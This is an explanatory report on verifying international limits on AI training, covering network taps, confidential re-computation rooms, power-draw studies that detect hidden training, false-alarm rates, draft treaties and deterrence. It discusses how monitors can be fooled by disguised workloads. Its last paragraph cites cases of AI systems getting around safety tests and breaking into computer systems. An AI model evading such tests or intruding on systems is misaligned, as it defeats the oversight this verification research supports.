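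All three sets of computers must produce the same answer before anything leaves the room. They release only that answer, in a form the parties agreed on in advance. It may be just the list of hashes they checked if there is no problem, or it can identify suspicious batches without revealing their contents. If the computers produce different answers, they release nothing and people investigate. Someone could still leak one bit of information by deliberately causing a failure, so the parties would agree on how many failures to tolerate.

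The isolated room has a precedent in nuclear arms control. An American system called CIVET analyzes radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passes. Çankaya adds a way to avoid relying on a single trusted computer. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Çankaya's design, each side has to trust only its own computers and some glass and optical parts that both can inspect.

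Çankaya suggests that the room might be replaced by a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way for the company to prove that it ran a computation correctly without showing anyone the data. One existing system takes 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a fairly small language model. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof passed, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rule. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, if all requests took equal work, the rule-breaking requests would use the computing power of fewer than 56 chips, which would need over ten years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips to produce the same number of proofs.

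### Objections to the design

One reader of Çankaya's draft doubted that companies could repeat their computations exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. An exact repeat requires the company to record its hardware, its software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. The reader argued that a single unpredictable component would prevent an exact match, and that freezing every component would make monitored data centers slow and expensive. Çankaya replied that popular inference software already gives repeatable results, and has reproduced the arithmetic of a small open model, Qwen3 4B. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

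Training is also harder to tap. The monitored boundary may have to enclose an entire cluster, or else the taps must handle internal links that carry far more data. Çankaya proposes starting with inference checks and inspecting finished models until training checks are ready. That would partly help to enforce a training cap, because chips shown to be busy with inference can't also be training a large model. But inspectors would still need training checks for every cluster that a company said it was using to train permitted models.

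Çankaya wants AI programs inside the room to judge whether anyone is using a model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud. These programs would raise some false alarms, and other readers worried that if there were many, inspectors might start dismissing real violations as errors. This is a serious objection to a rule about purposes, but it matters less for a numerical cap, which requires less judgment.

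The largest gap is that the design fails if a state can build data centers that inspectors don't know about. When a reader pointed this out, Çankaya agreed but left the problem out of the draft, saying that its solutions seemed more political than technical.

### What human inspectors would still have to do

Taps and isolated rooms work only if nobody tampers with them. In Çankaya's design, guards and cameras constantly record who enters the data center and which devices they touch. They also monitor the outer perimeter and the cables to the taps, and guards respond when sensors detect suspicious radio or sound signals. At random intervals, inspectors check seals, confirm who made each device, and take optical parts to a laboratory. Çankaya suggests choosing guards and inspectors from different backgrounds so that they watch one another.

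A post staffed day and night needs about five full-time workers, so two posts at each of 100 data centers would need about 1,000, roughly as many people as the IAEA's whole safeguards department. Cameras could replace some of them. The isolated room would need the strictest protection because it would contain the company's model and its customers' data. Çankaya thinks the room could be as small as three server racks. The draft leaves open how the parties would install the equipment securely and supply the room with power.

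People would also have to interpret the results. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software bug or a faulty chip, and comparing hashes can't determine which. Çankaya wants the parties to test the system for common errors first, then agree on how much more a company must reveal at each stage of an investigation. Inspectors may also need to decide whether to blame the company that rented the chips, the cloud provider or the government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and governments to report violations they discover. A provider or government that failed to report a violation it should have noticed would then come under suspicion too.

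Some investigations will need questions that the inspection software wasn't written to ask. Human examiners can follow up on surprising findings, but they will remember any secrets they see. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating examiners who volunteer for it, or using AI examiners whose memory the parties can erase. An AI examiner would have to be reliable enough for both governments to trust it, so human examiners with limited access may have to do the first investigations.

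### How soon the parts could be ready

Harack and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, expect rules on data center computations to be verifiable after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes needs special monitoring devices in data centers and a separate data center, verified by both sides, where computations can be repeated confidentially. Baker and colleagues don't give dates, but they expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be available first. They think the hardware layers would probably be open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress.

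Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each method would take to design and put into use, assuming that governments treated AI as urgently as the United States treated terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They report low confidence in most of these estimates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy of 20 methods from April 2026, rates how far engineers have publicly developed each one. Where its sources disagree, it uses the more cautious rating. In the table, "near-term" means that a method needs engineering work but no basic research.

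| Method | Scher and Thiergart | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in data centers | Under 1 year | Usable now |
| Registry of chips and owners | Under 1 year | Near-term |
| Locating chips by timed signals | 2–4 years | Near-term in software; research needed for strong protection against tampering |
| Repeating parts of a training run | 1–5 years | Research needed |
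| Monitoring processor sealed in with the AI chip | 2–5 years | Research needed |

The two studies agree that inspectors could count chips well before they could verify computations. They differ mostly on what governments would allow. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements would be verifiable even if states needed them very soon, because inspectors with enough physical access could make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that an agreement may have to cover it. If so, states can't let inspectors look around freely and have to wait for equipment that protects secrets. This assumption seems more realistic for rival great powers.

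The studies also disagree about limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective options if an agreement comes soon. The taxonomy rates external limits on cluster size as near-term, but rates limits built into chips as speculative and doubts that they would be useful for long. It reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, so the limits might still work for some years, but an agreement that depended on them would need regular review.

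Methods that require new AI chips would take the longest to put in place. The taxonomy cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop meters inside chips, then another four years before enough chips have them. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the meters. Harack and colleagues' timetable is shorter because their scheme adds devices to existing data centers.

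The dates also depend on when work starts. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that a chip registry would take less than a year. Two years later no international registry exists, but no group of governments has ordered one, so this doesn't show the estimate was wrong. Funding has also been scarce. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of monitoring devices, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for such hardware more generally.

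Practical work has begun on a small scale. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls Lucid's tests, tries to defeat the equipment, and publishes the results, including failures. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo writes that the engineers still need to know which claims governments and companies most want to verify.

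## Laboratory tests of detecting AI training

One advantage of power sensors, one of the hardware layers of verification, is that inspectors can own them. A chip's owner can falsify what its software reports, but a sensor clamped to the supply cable bypasses that software. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that researchers had already identified computations from chip activity, though only where nobody was trying to hide anything. Three studies from September, October and November 2026 tested whether an inspector could detect AI training from electricity use.

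### One chip and 930 recordings

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 to measure the magnetic field of the current. They sampled the signal about 10 million times a second in five-second recordings. For each of 17 language models, they made ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training, or 680 in all. Another 250 recordings covered 25 workloads that were not AI, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and sitting idle.

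They used these recordings to build a classifier that labels a recording as training, inference or non-AI work. It was right 97 percent of the time on language models that were not used to build it. Calling every recording "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time.

Training is recognizable because it repeats three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes some examples. In the backward pass, the chip works out how each of the model's internal numbers should change, and in the optimizer update it changes them. Inference needs only the forward pass. The optimizer update stands out most. It appears in the recording as a brief dip, probably because the chip spends much of this phase waiting for data to move to and from memory.

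The classifier was still right about 95 percent of the time with 1/256 as many samples, so it did not need such a fast sensor. At two bytes per sample, probes on 100,000 chips would produce 2 terabytes of data a second at the full rate and 8 gigabytes at the lower one. A slower sensor might also protect secrets better. Other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's design and even its internal numbers, so an inspector's probe could be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp did not measure what secrets could be recovered from their recordings.

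Their inference recordings also covered only prompt processing. A chatbot's chips spend much of their time generating answers piece by piece, which uses the hardware differently.

### The rhythm of a whole data center

Putting a probe on every chip would be laborious, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a single meter on a building's power supply. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then pause together to exchange results about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

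All of the detection results come from simulated power readings. The simulation of training uses a published model based on real measurements, in which power falls by about 30 percent during each pause. The team had to invent the simulation of inference and has not compared it with a real data center, because companies keep such data private. The team's own measurements came from a single Nvidia A100 and mainly concerned what hiding training would cost an operator. A single chip is a poor substitute for a data center because it has no other chips to wait for, and the rhythm of training changed the A100's power by only about 0.4 percent.

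The detector has to follow a rhythm that speeds up and slows down, so the team borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and looks for a frequency that stands out in each. Its score is:

V = (ΣL − ΣJ) / 36

L measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much the chosen frequency stands out from the others in its frame, and J is the number of steps the frequency has moved since the previous frame. The detector picks the path through the frames with the highest score. A training run scores well because its rhythm is strong and drifts slowly. Inference scores poorly because its peaks are scattered, and jumping between them lowers the score more than the peaks raise it.

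The detector caught at least 96 percent of five-minute periods with a large training run when its alarm was set to go off in 1 percent of periods without one. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Detection could also fall to about half if power equipment happened to suppress the training run's rhythm before it reached the meter.

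Other work can have a similar rhythm, including some scientific computing and inference on large batches of documents. A permitted training run would also set off the detector. Under a training cap, inspectors need to know how large a run is, which the rhythm alone doesn't show.

Total energy use seems the obvious way to measure size, but the same team found that it gives only a loose limit. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power reading could fail to rule out:

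hidden operations ≤ (D × (r₁ − r₂) + E) / r₃

D is the number of declared operations, r₁ and r₂ are the most and least energy each might use, E is the uncertainty about energy used for everything else, and r₃ is the least energy a hidden operation could use. Suppose a company declares 100 operations that might each take between 1.0 and 1.3 units of energy, a hidden operation takes at least 0.5, and E is zero. Inspectors could not rule out 60 hidden operations. Hidden work must also fit in the time the declared work leaves free.

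An analysis of measurements from A100 chips found that power readings alone could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of a chip's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 because the chip does some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) If inspectors could also repeat the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9 percent at best. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 5.9 percent of a year's full capacity is about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 19 times a cap of 10²⁵ but a fifth of a cap of 10²⁷. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, so a real violator might hide less. Even so, an energy meter looks nearly useless for enforcing a cap as low as 10²⁵ FLOP, though useful for one as high as 10²⁷.

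### Checking declared work against supply current

The November study used a different approach, which Scher and Thiergart had proposed. Inspectors learn to recognize the owner's declared work rather than AI training, and they investigate anything that does not match the declaration. They need no examples of forbidden work.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether supply current could be used to check declared work on one H200 GPU, using 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared activities were a small language model reading prompts, the same model writing answers, and the chip sitting idle. Software learned the usual pattern of current for each activity, then scored every later five-second stretch by how unusual it was. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 percent of a separate set of declared recordings exceeded it. To avoid reacting to a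 single odd reading, the monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive stretches exceeded the threshold.

The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the stretches that contained training. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes. This count slightly overstates the software's performance, because an alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only half an hour of that time.

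The method depends on the quality of the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling and prompt reading out of them, the monitor sounded an alarm for almost the whole time the chip was idle, a failure inspectors would notice. A more dangerous mistake in assembling the recordings produced a monitor that missed all 188 episodes but raised no false alarms, so it appeared to work perfectly. Training during the reference recordings can have the same effect.

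Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording session and later run known training to check that the monitor still reacts. They would also need recordings from several days, because in a rough test, a reference made in a few minutes flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. A data center that serves many models and updates them often would need many more recordings, and Kimpson did not test how quickly that number would grow.

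An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor reacted just as strongly to undeclared scientific computing and to a training run that discarded every change to the model. An inspectorate would have to require the owner to explain an alarm, as the IAEA does with a broken seal.

All three studies also tested detection against deliberate disguise. Detection rates mostly stayed at 95 percent or higher, but the hardest cases were exceptions. In the September study, these cases cut detection to 48–88 percent before an added rule restored it to at least 98 percent. In the October simulation, 13 percent of runs in the hardest cases went undetected through a full day of monitoring.

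### Other chips, and what one chip cannot show

In an earlier study, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a wider range of hardware. They used nine Nvidia models, from a laptop chip to the B200, in groups of up to eight. Their classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly labeled other work as training 3.06 percent of the time. It also worked on a chip model when they built it with data from only the other eight. A classifier built with data from one consumer chip was often wrong more than half the time on data center chips.

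These readings came from sensors inside the chips, which report power, temperature and memory use once a second. The chip owner's software passes the readings on and could forge them, so the result would help inspectors only if manufacturers added a secure way to read the sensors. The result suggests that the signs of training are similar across several generations of Nvidia hardware. None of the studies tested other manufacturers' chips, which an agreement with China would have to cover.

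Classifiers can also fail on new recordings from a familiar chip. Kimpson ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on the November data, which also came from an H200. One labeled every stretch of prompt reading as training, and the other did so for only 2.4 percent. The two studies used different equipment settings and workloads, so this is not a fair comparison between them, but inspectors would face similar differences between sites.

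The September and November results therefore do not prove that inspectors could detect a frontier training run. Such a run uses thousands of chips that wait for one another and exchange data, which changes how each one draws power. The models in the September study had up to 21 billion parameters, and the November model had only 168 million. Neither study tried to measure several chips with one sensor, as an inspector with a meter on a server rack would have to.

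### False alarms across 100,000 chips

If inspectors checked 100,000 chips once a day, even a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. The table applies the rates from the studies to a compliant site of that size.

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, one check per chip per day | 3.06 percent per check | 3,060 |
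| Kimpson, continuous monitoring of every chip | One in 8.8 hours | About 270,000 |
| Kimpson and colleagues, one simulated meter for the site | 1 percent per five minutes | About 3 |
| The same meter, combining a day's readings | 0.1 percent per day | One in about three years |

The figure of 270,000 is based on a single false alarm, so the true number could be very different, but no inspectorate could investigate close to that many. Even 3,060 alarms, at an hour each, would occupy about 380 inspectors working eight-hour days, more than a third of the staff of the IAEA's safeguards department. False alarms also weaken deterrence.

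Three independent checks in a row would reduce 3,060 random false alarms to about three, but a customer running an unusual program would probably set off a false alarm at every check.

Judging chips in groups makes more sense, since a training run that matters needs many of them for a long time. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were secretly training, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would flag about 4,020 chips a day instead of 3,060. If errors were independent, an honest site's daily count would rarely differ from 3,060 by more than about 110, so the extra 960 would be obvious. However, a software update that raised the false-alarm rate from 3 to 4 percent would produce a similar increase. Inspectors would need to know about such updates in advance and examine which chips were flagged.

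The building meter avoids most of this problem because it gives one result for the whole site. If 500 data centers each had a meter with a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm per day, there would be about one false alarm every two days worldwide, which an inspectorate could handle. But the 0.1 percent rate comes from a simulation, and a real building may have regular patterns that the simulation lacks.

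### Trial inspections of working data centers

As of early December 2026, nobody has published an account of a trial inspection of a working frontier data center. Amodo, which hosted the H200 hardware for both single-chip studies, describes only small pilots, its own and one by Lucid Computing.

*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the test closest to a real inspection. Lucid Computing plans to monitor 16 H100 chips in a research institute's cluster while the institute's normal work continues. Over 18 months, the equipment is supposed to show where the chips are, how their owner uses them and which model is loaded. One target is to estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, an error of that size could hide 12 training runs a year, each at a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has worked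 out how to scale from 16 chips to 100,000.

Researchers can also apply to install equipment in a commercial data center in Sunnyvale, California. Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* offers them one cabinet there, where they can practice fitting sensors and working around maintenance schedules. The program has no large training cluster, so they could not use it to test whether the October detector works.

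*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centers. Inspectors and satellites could check that they stayed off, and better instruments would later let them reopen for permitted work.

A proper trial could be modeled on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Amodo cites as a precedent. In that experiment, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site. Two countries could similarly install the same type of meter at one data center each. The hosts would switch between training and inference on a secret schedule, and the visitors would try to work it out from the readings.

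## Proposed AI agreements and the objections to them

A joint trial of power meters would show whether one instrument works, but an agreement also has to settle where the instruments go, who reads them and what happens after an alarm. Researchers have drafted agreements with very different goals, and the drafts show how much inspection each goal would require.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

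*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with a commentary on each article, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, the organization behind Scher and Thiergart's 2024 study. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they want every country to stop working toward it until researchers know how to control it, which might take decades. They accept that governments aren't ready to sign, so the draft is better evidence of what inspectors would have to do under a near-total halt than of what states would agree to.

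The draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Some 2025 models had already exceeded that limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. Many such models are free to download, so no treaty could withdraw them, but the draft forbids retraining them with more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need permission. The developer must show inspectors the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size, and may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.

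The limit on hardware is stricter. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Chips would count as one group if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one job. States would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until someone certified its destruction. Companies could keep their large data centers, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into bigger sites and use them remotely.

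Inspectors would have continuous access to the monitored sites. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. The draft therefore depends less on unfinished instruments than most proposals do, but a data center would sit idle if verification failed. Governments could negotiate more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors for military and intelligence sites. A government that wanted to cheat would probably do it at those sites, and automated checks are the least mature part of the system.

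Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every American commercial nuclear plant. Those inspectors work for the plant's own government, so the example is weak support for admitting inspectors from a rival country. The American inspectors who lived at Votkinsk are a closer precedent, but they stayed outside the factory.

A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. Either country could veto decisions by the council's technical staff, and the council could take new action only if both agreed. The council would also approve challenge inspections, and if these too require joint agreement, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by denying the accused state a vote. A veto would do the most damage at undeclared sites, where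 challenge inspections matter most.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because either would make the limits easier to evade. Inspectors would check compliance mainly by interviewing researchers and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and interviewing each of them twice a year would take about 23 full-time interviewers doing two interviews a day. Covering the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would take about 320. Those numbers are manageable, but the draft lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview, and someone who knows about a secret project is unlikely to mention it in front of an official.

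Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because they judged that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research simply by running. That judgment holds less well now, because AI has since taken over a growing share of the research at leading companies. An agreement signed now would probably have to check what finished models are working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting a new training run.

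### How long 16 chips would take

The table assumes that an H100 does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. That is half its full speed, slightly more than the 40 percent assumed in earlier sections.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 6 years |
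| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴, half the time in the table, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. Their figure is safer for planning because the draft counts every 8-bit operation in full. By either estimate, a single hidden set of 16 chips would take years to break the ban. But it could pass the 10²² reporting threshold within a week or two, so outside monitored sites, enforcing that threshold would depend largely on self-reporting.

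A more determined violator would link many small sets of chips. Sixty-three sets of 16, each in a different office, contain 1,008 chips. Together they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days if the distance between them did not slow the run, or in 30 days if it made the run 30 percent slower. Linking them would break the rules, but an inspector who visited one office would find a permitted number of chips. The million untraced chips that Koopmanschap and Barten guess at would make 62,500 such sets.

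Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their limit of 16 chips is therefore far below what they expect inspectors to detect. The limit could still serve as a "red light" like the one proposed in 1946, because 200 unregistered chips would be a violation whatever they were computing.

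The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. A site with 100,000 chips could start a training run and pass the cap in less than six hours. Visits therefore can't enforce such a low cap at large data centers, however short the notice. Inspectors would have to be on site already, or instruments would have to raise an alarm within minutes.

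### Belfield's phased agency

Belfield's goal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) is less drastic. Companies could keep training larger models, but governments would know about every frontier training run in advance and check its risks. Belfield starts the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and expects it to rise. A site with 1,000 chips would need six years to reach that threshold, so inspectors could concentrate on the largest data centers and the five to ten companies that use them.

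National rules would come first. Companies would tell their government about planned training runs and large data centers, and auditors would receive anonymized reports of chip use. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is busy. This protects secrets, but the auditor can't tell forbidden training from permitted work that someone forgot to report.

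An International AI Agency would then grow in five phases. It would first test frontier models, then build up the network of national AI safety institutes, agree on safeguards at summits, monitor whether countries followed them, and finally hold trial audits and inspections of data centers. Inspectors would check for tampering and missing chips.

Checking racks at random would be a good way to look for missing chips. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips in racks of 32, and the owner has secretly removed about 1,000 of them by emptying 32 racks. Inspectors who opened 300 of the 3,125 racks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one empty. If the owner instead took one chip from each of 1,000 racks to make the gaps less obvious, inspectors who opened just ten racks would have about the same chance of finding a missing chip. These figures assume that inspectors can tell a working chip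 from a dummy.

Countries would join because a linked agreement would let only compliant ones import advanced chips. Sellers would be imposing this condition, as they did with exported supercomputers, so it would give little leverage over China. Belfield also proposes a frontier AI project led by the United States and its allies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. The plan would therefore do more to organize friendly countries than to reassure rivals. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the American order on reporting large training runs, which the plan partly relied on.

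History still supports the gradual approach, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. MIRI's researchers describe a staged version of their draft that starts with transparency measures. But they warn that bringing chips under monitoring in stages would give states more chances to hide some, and the number of chips to trace keeps growing in the meantime.

In a paper published on 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western scholars, address an earlier step than either plan. They examine how the two countries could turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims, and they distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Audits and interviews seem to fit the first category, zero-knowledge proofs the second, and network taps and power meters the third. They treat the approaches as complementary, which is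 sensible because the methods fail in different ways. For example, an audit can miss a lie that a power meter would expose, but a power meter can't show whether a company included banned data.

### Whether the IAEA is a good model

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" point out that a country needs more uranium for every bomb, but it has to train or steal an AI model only once and can then copy it without inspectors noticing.

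Belfield replies that inspectors would track the hardware. The nuclear items that supplier countries control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. This answers the critics on training, but tracking hardware would not help once a dangerous model exists, so an agreement would have to stop a training run before it finished. Belfield accepts that the approach would be much less attractive if better algorithms let people train such models on modest hardware.

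In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) raises political problems that would remain even if the technical ones were solved. Governments created the IAEA after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, so they agreed about the danger, but experts still disagree about whether and when AI could cause a comparable disaster. An inspectorate also can't make powerful states enforce its findings. After the OPCW found Syria in violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention and suspended some of its rights in 2021, Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW did not open an official investigation of Russia.

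Even so, Wasil doesn't reject inspections. The IAEA's reports gave governments information about Iran that they could not easily have obtained otherwise, and an AI agreement would not have to last forever. Ten, 30 or 50 years might be enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced AI safely. That is a good answer to anyone who demands a permanent solution, but if countries keep adding chips during those years, the end of the agreement could start a faster race than the one it interrupted. For this reason, the MIRI draft lets the council limit annual chip production.

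### What inspectors might steal

Under the MIRI draft, a rival's inspectors would read all the code and data for every medium-sized training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could leak sensitive information and that their plan would give up America's lead in AI. Their safeguards are supervised access, a log of what each inspector opened, and a ban on taking away data or storage devices. These would not stop an inspector from remembering an idea. The list of approved techniques might help more, since a run that uses only methods both sides already know has fewer ideas to steal, though its data could still include medical records or trade secrets.

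Another reply, from the Australian Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026), is that inspectors could come from countries without frontier AI companies. They would have no company at home to favor and no advanced program to improve with stolen methods. Australia has some relevant experience from hosting 21 monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban treaty, and engineers could test equipment at its 160 data centers.

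Using inspectors from third countries would reduce the temptation to spy, but an Australian inspector could still pass secrets to the United States. The article concedes that China is unlikely to see a US ally as neutral. Adding inspectors from countries closer to China would balance the team but create another possible source of leaks. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Governments that suspicious will want to send their own inspectors. They might accept neutral inspectors inside the buildings if each government could examine the instruments beforehand and receive the same results.

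### Rules that go out of date

The computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two thirds each year. Scher and colleagues note that the largest cluster an agreement could safely leave unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 chips would become about five after one year and two after two years, and after three years a single H100 chip would be too powerful. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

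To deal with this, the draft would let the head of the technical staff change the limits immediately, although the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The draft would also restrict research to slow the improvements. Without those restrictions, inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues regard as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

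Inspectors would find it much harder to verify a research ban than to count chips, because a new idea may exist only in someone's head. However, showing that an idea works on a large model takes many chips, which should be in monitored sites. If permitted medium-sized models suddenly became much more capable, that would also suggest that someone had broken the ban. Inspectors would still miss most small experiments, and a few years of those could produce a large jump in capability.

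The ban might also fail in court. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI research would affect far more people. An agreement with Belfield's more modest goal could omit the ban and raise its threshold over time, but it would not hold AI at its present level.

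### Who would control the inspectors

An organization that can approve training runs, track researchers and switch off chips would be very powerful. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would hold most of that power. Scher and colleagues compare the draft's council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members. A university in Kenya that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need American and Chinese inspectors to come and sign the approval, unless the council had exempted that kind of work. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips at all.

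They reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. They also suggest limiting the inspectors' authority, making their work transparent and adding other countries to the council.

The comparison with uncontrolled development is fair only if that development would produce superintelligence soon. Someone who doubts this would have to accept a definite concentration of power to prevent a speculative one. An agreement could also grant some of the powers without the others. Inspectors can count chips without tracking scientists' jobs, and they can report a violation without being able to disable a country's data centers. Each extra power needs its own justification, and remote shutdown needs the most, because a dispute between the two council members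 could leave other countries' hospitals or banks without the AI they use.

### Intelligence and deterrence instead of inspectors

Other proposals would do without inspectors. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the best-known one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that rivals would sabotage a country's bid for dominance in AI, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with attacks on data centers, and that fear of this would discourage countries from trying. They call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

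This approach has several advantages over a treaty. Intelligence agencies don't need permission and are already at work, and companies don't have to give foreign inspectors access to their models. The nuclear record also gives the approach some support, since Israeli intelligence and bombs did more to stop Syria's reactor than the Security Council did.

Its greatest weakness is false alarms, because satellites can't show what a data center is computing. If a country watches 100 of its rival's large data centers, and each year has a 2 percent chance of wrongly concluding that any given one hosts a forbidden project, it would make about two such mistakes a year. Inspectors could correct many of them by visiting the site. Without inspectors, the country would have to choose between ignoring the warning and sabotaging a nuclear-armed rival. The sabotage might also fail, because the owner could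 have copied the unfinished model to another site.

Intelligence and inspections can also work together. The MIRI draft relies on national intelligence to find undeclared sites, and Scher and colleagues see another benefit in gathering chips in known places, where other countries could disable them if a violator refused to stop. But a chip register that could also serve as a target list gives governments a reason to hide some chips. A treaty could protect declared sites from attack, as the agreement between India and Pakistan does, but lift that protection if the parties formally found a violation. A country that feared a surprise attack might not trust others to wait for that finding.

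### What governments have accepted so far

Diplomacy on AI moved quickly in the second half of 2026 but did not get as far as inspections. In July all UN members were invited to Geneva for a meeting that the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes as their first dedicated to governing AI. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched an appeal. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cites recent cases of AI systems getting around safety tests and breaking into real computer systems.

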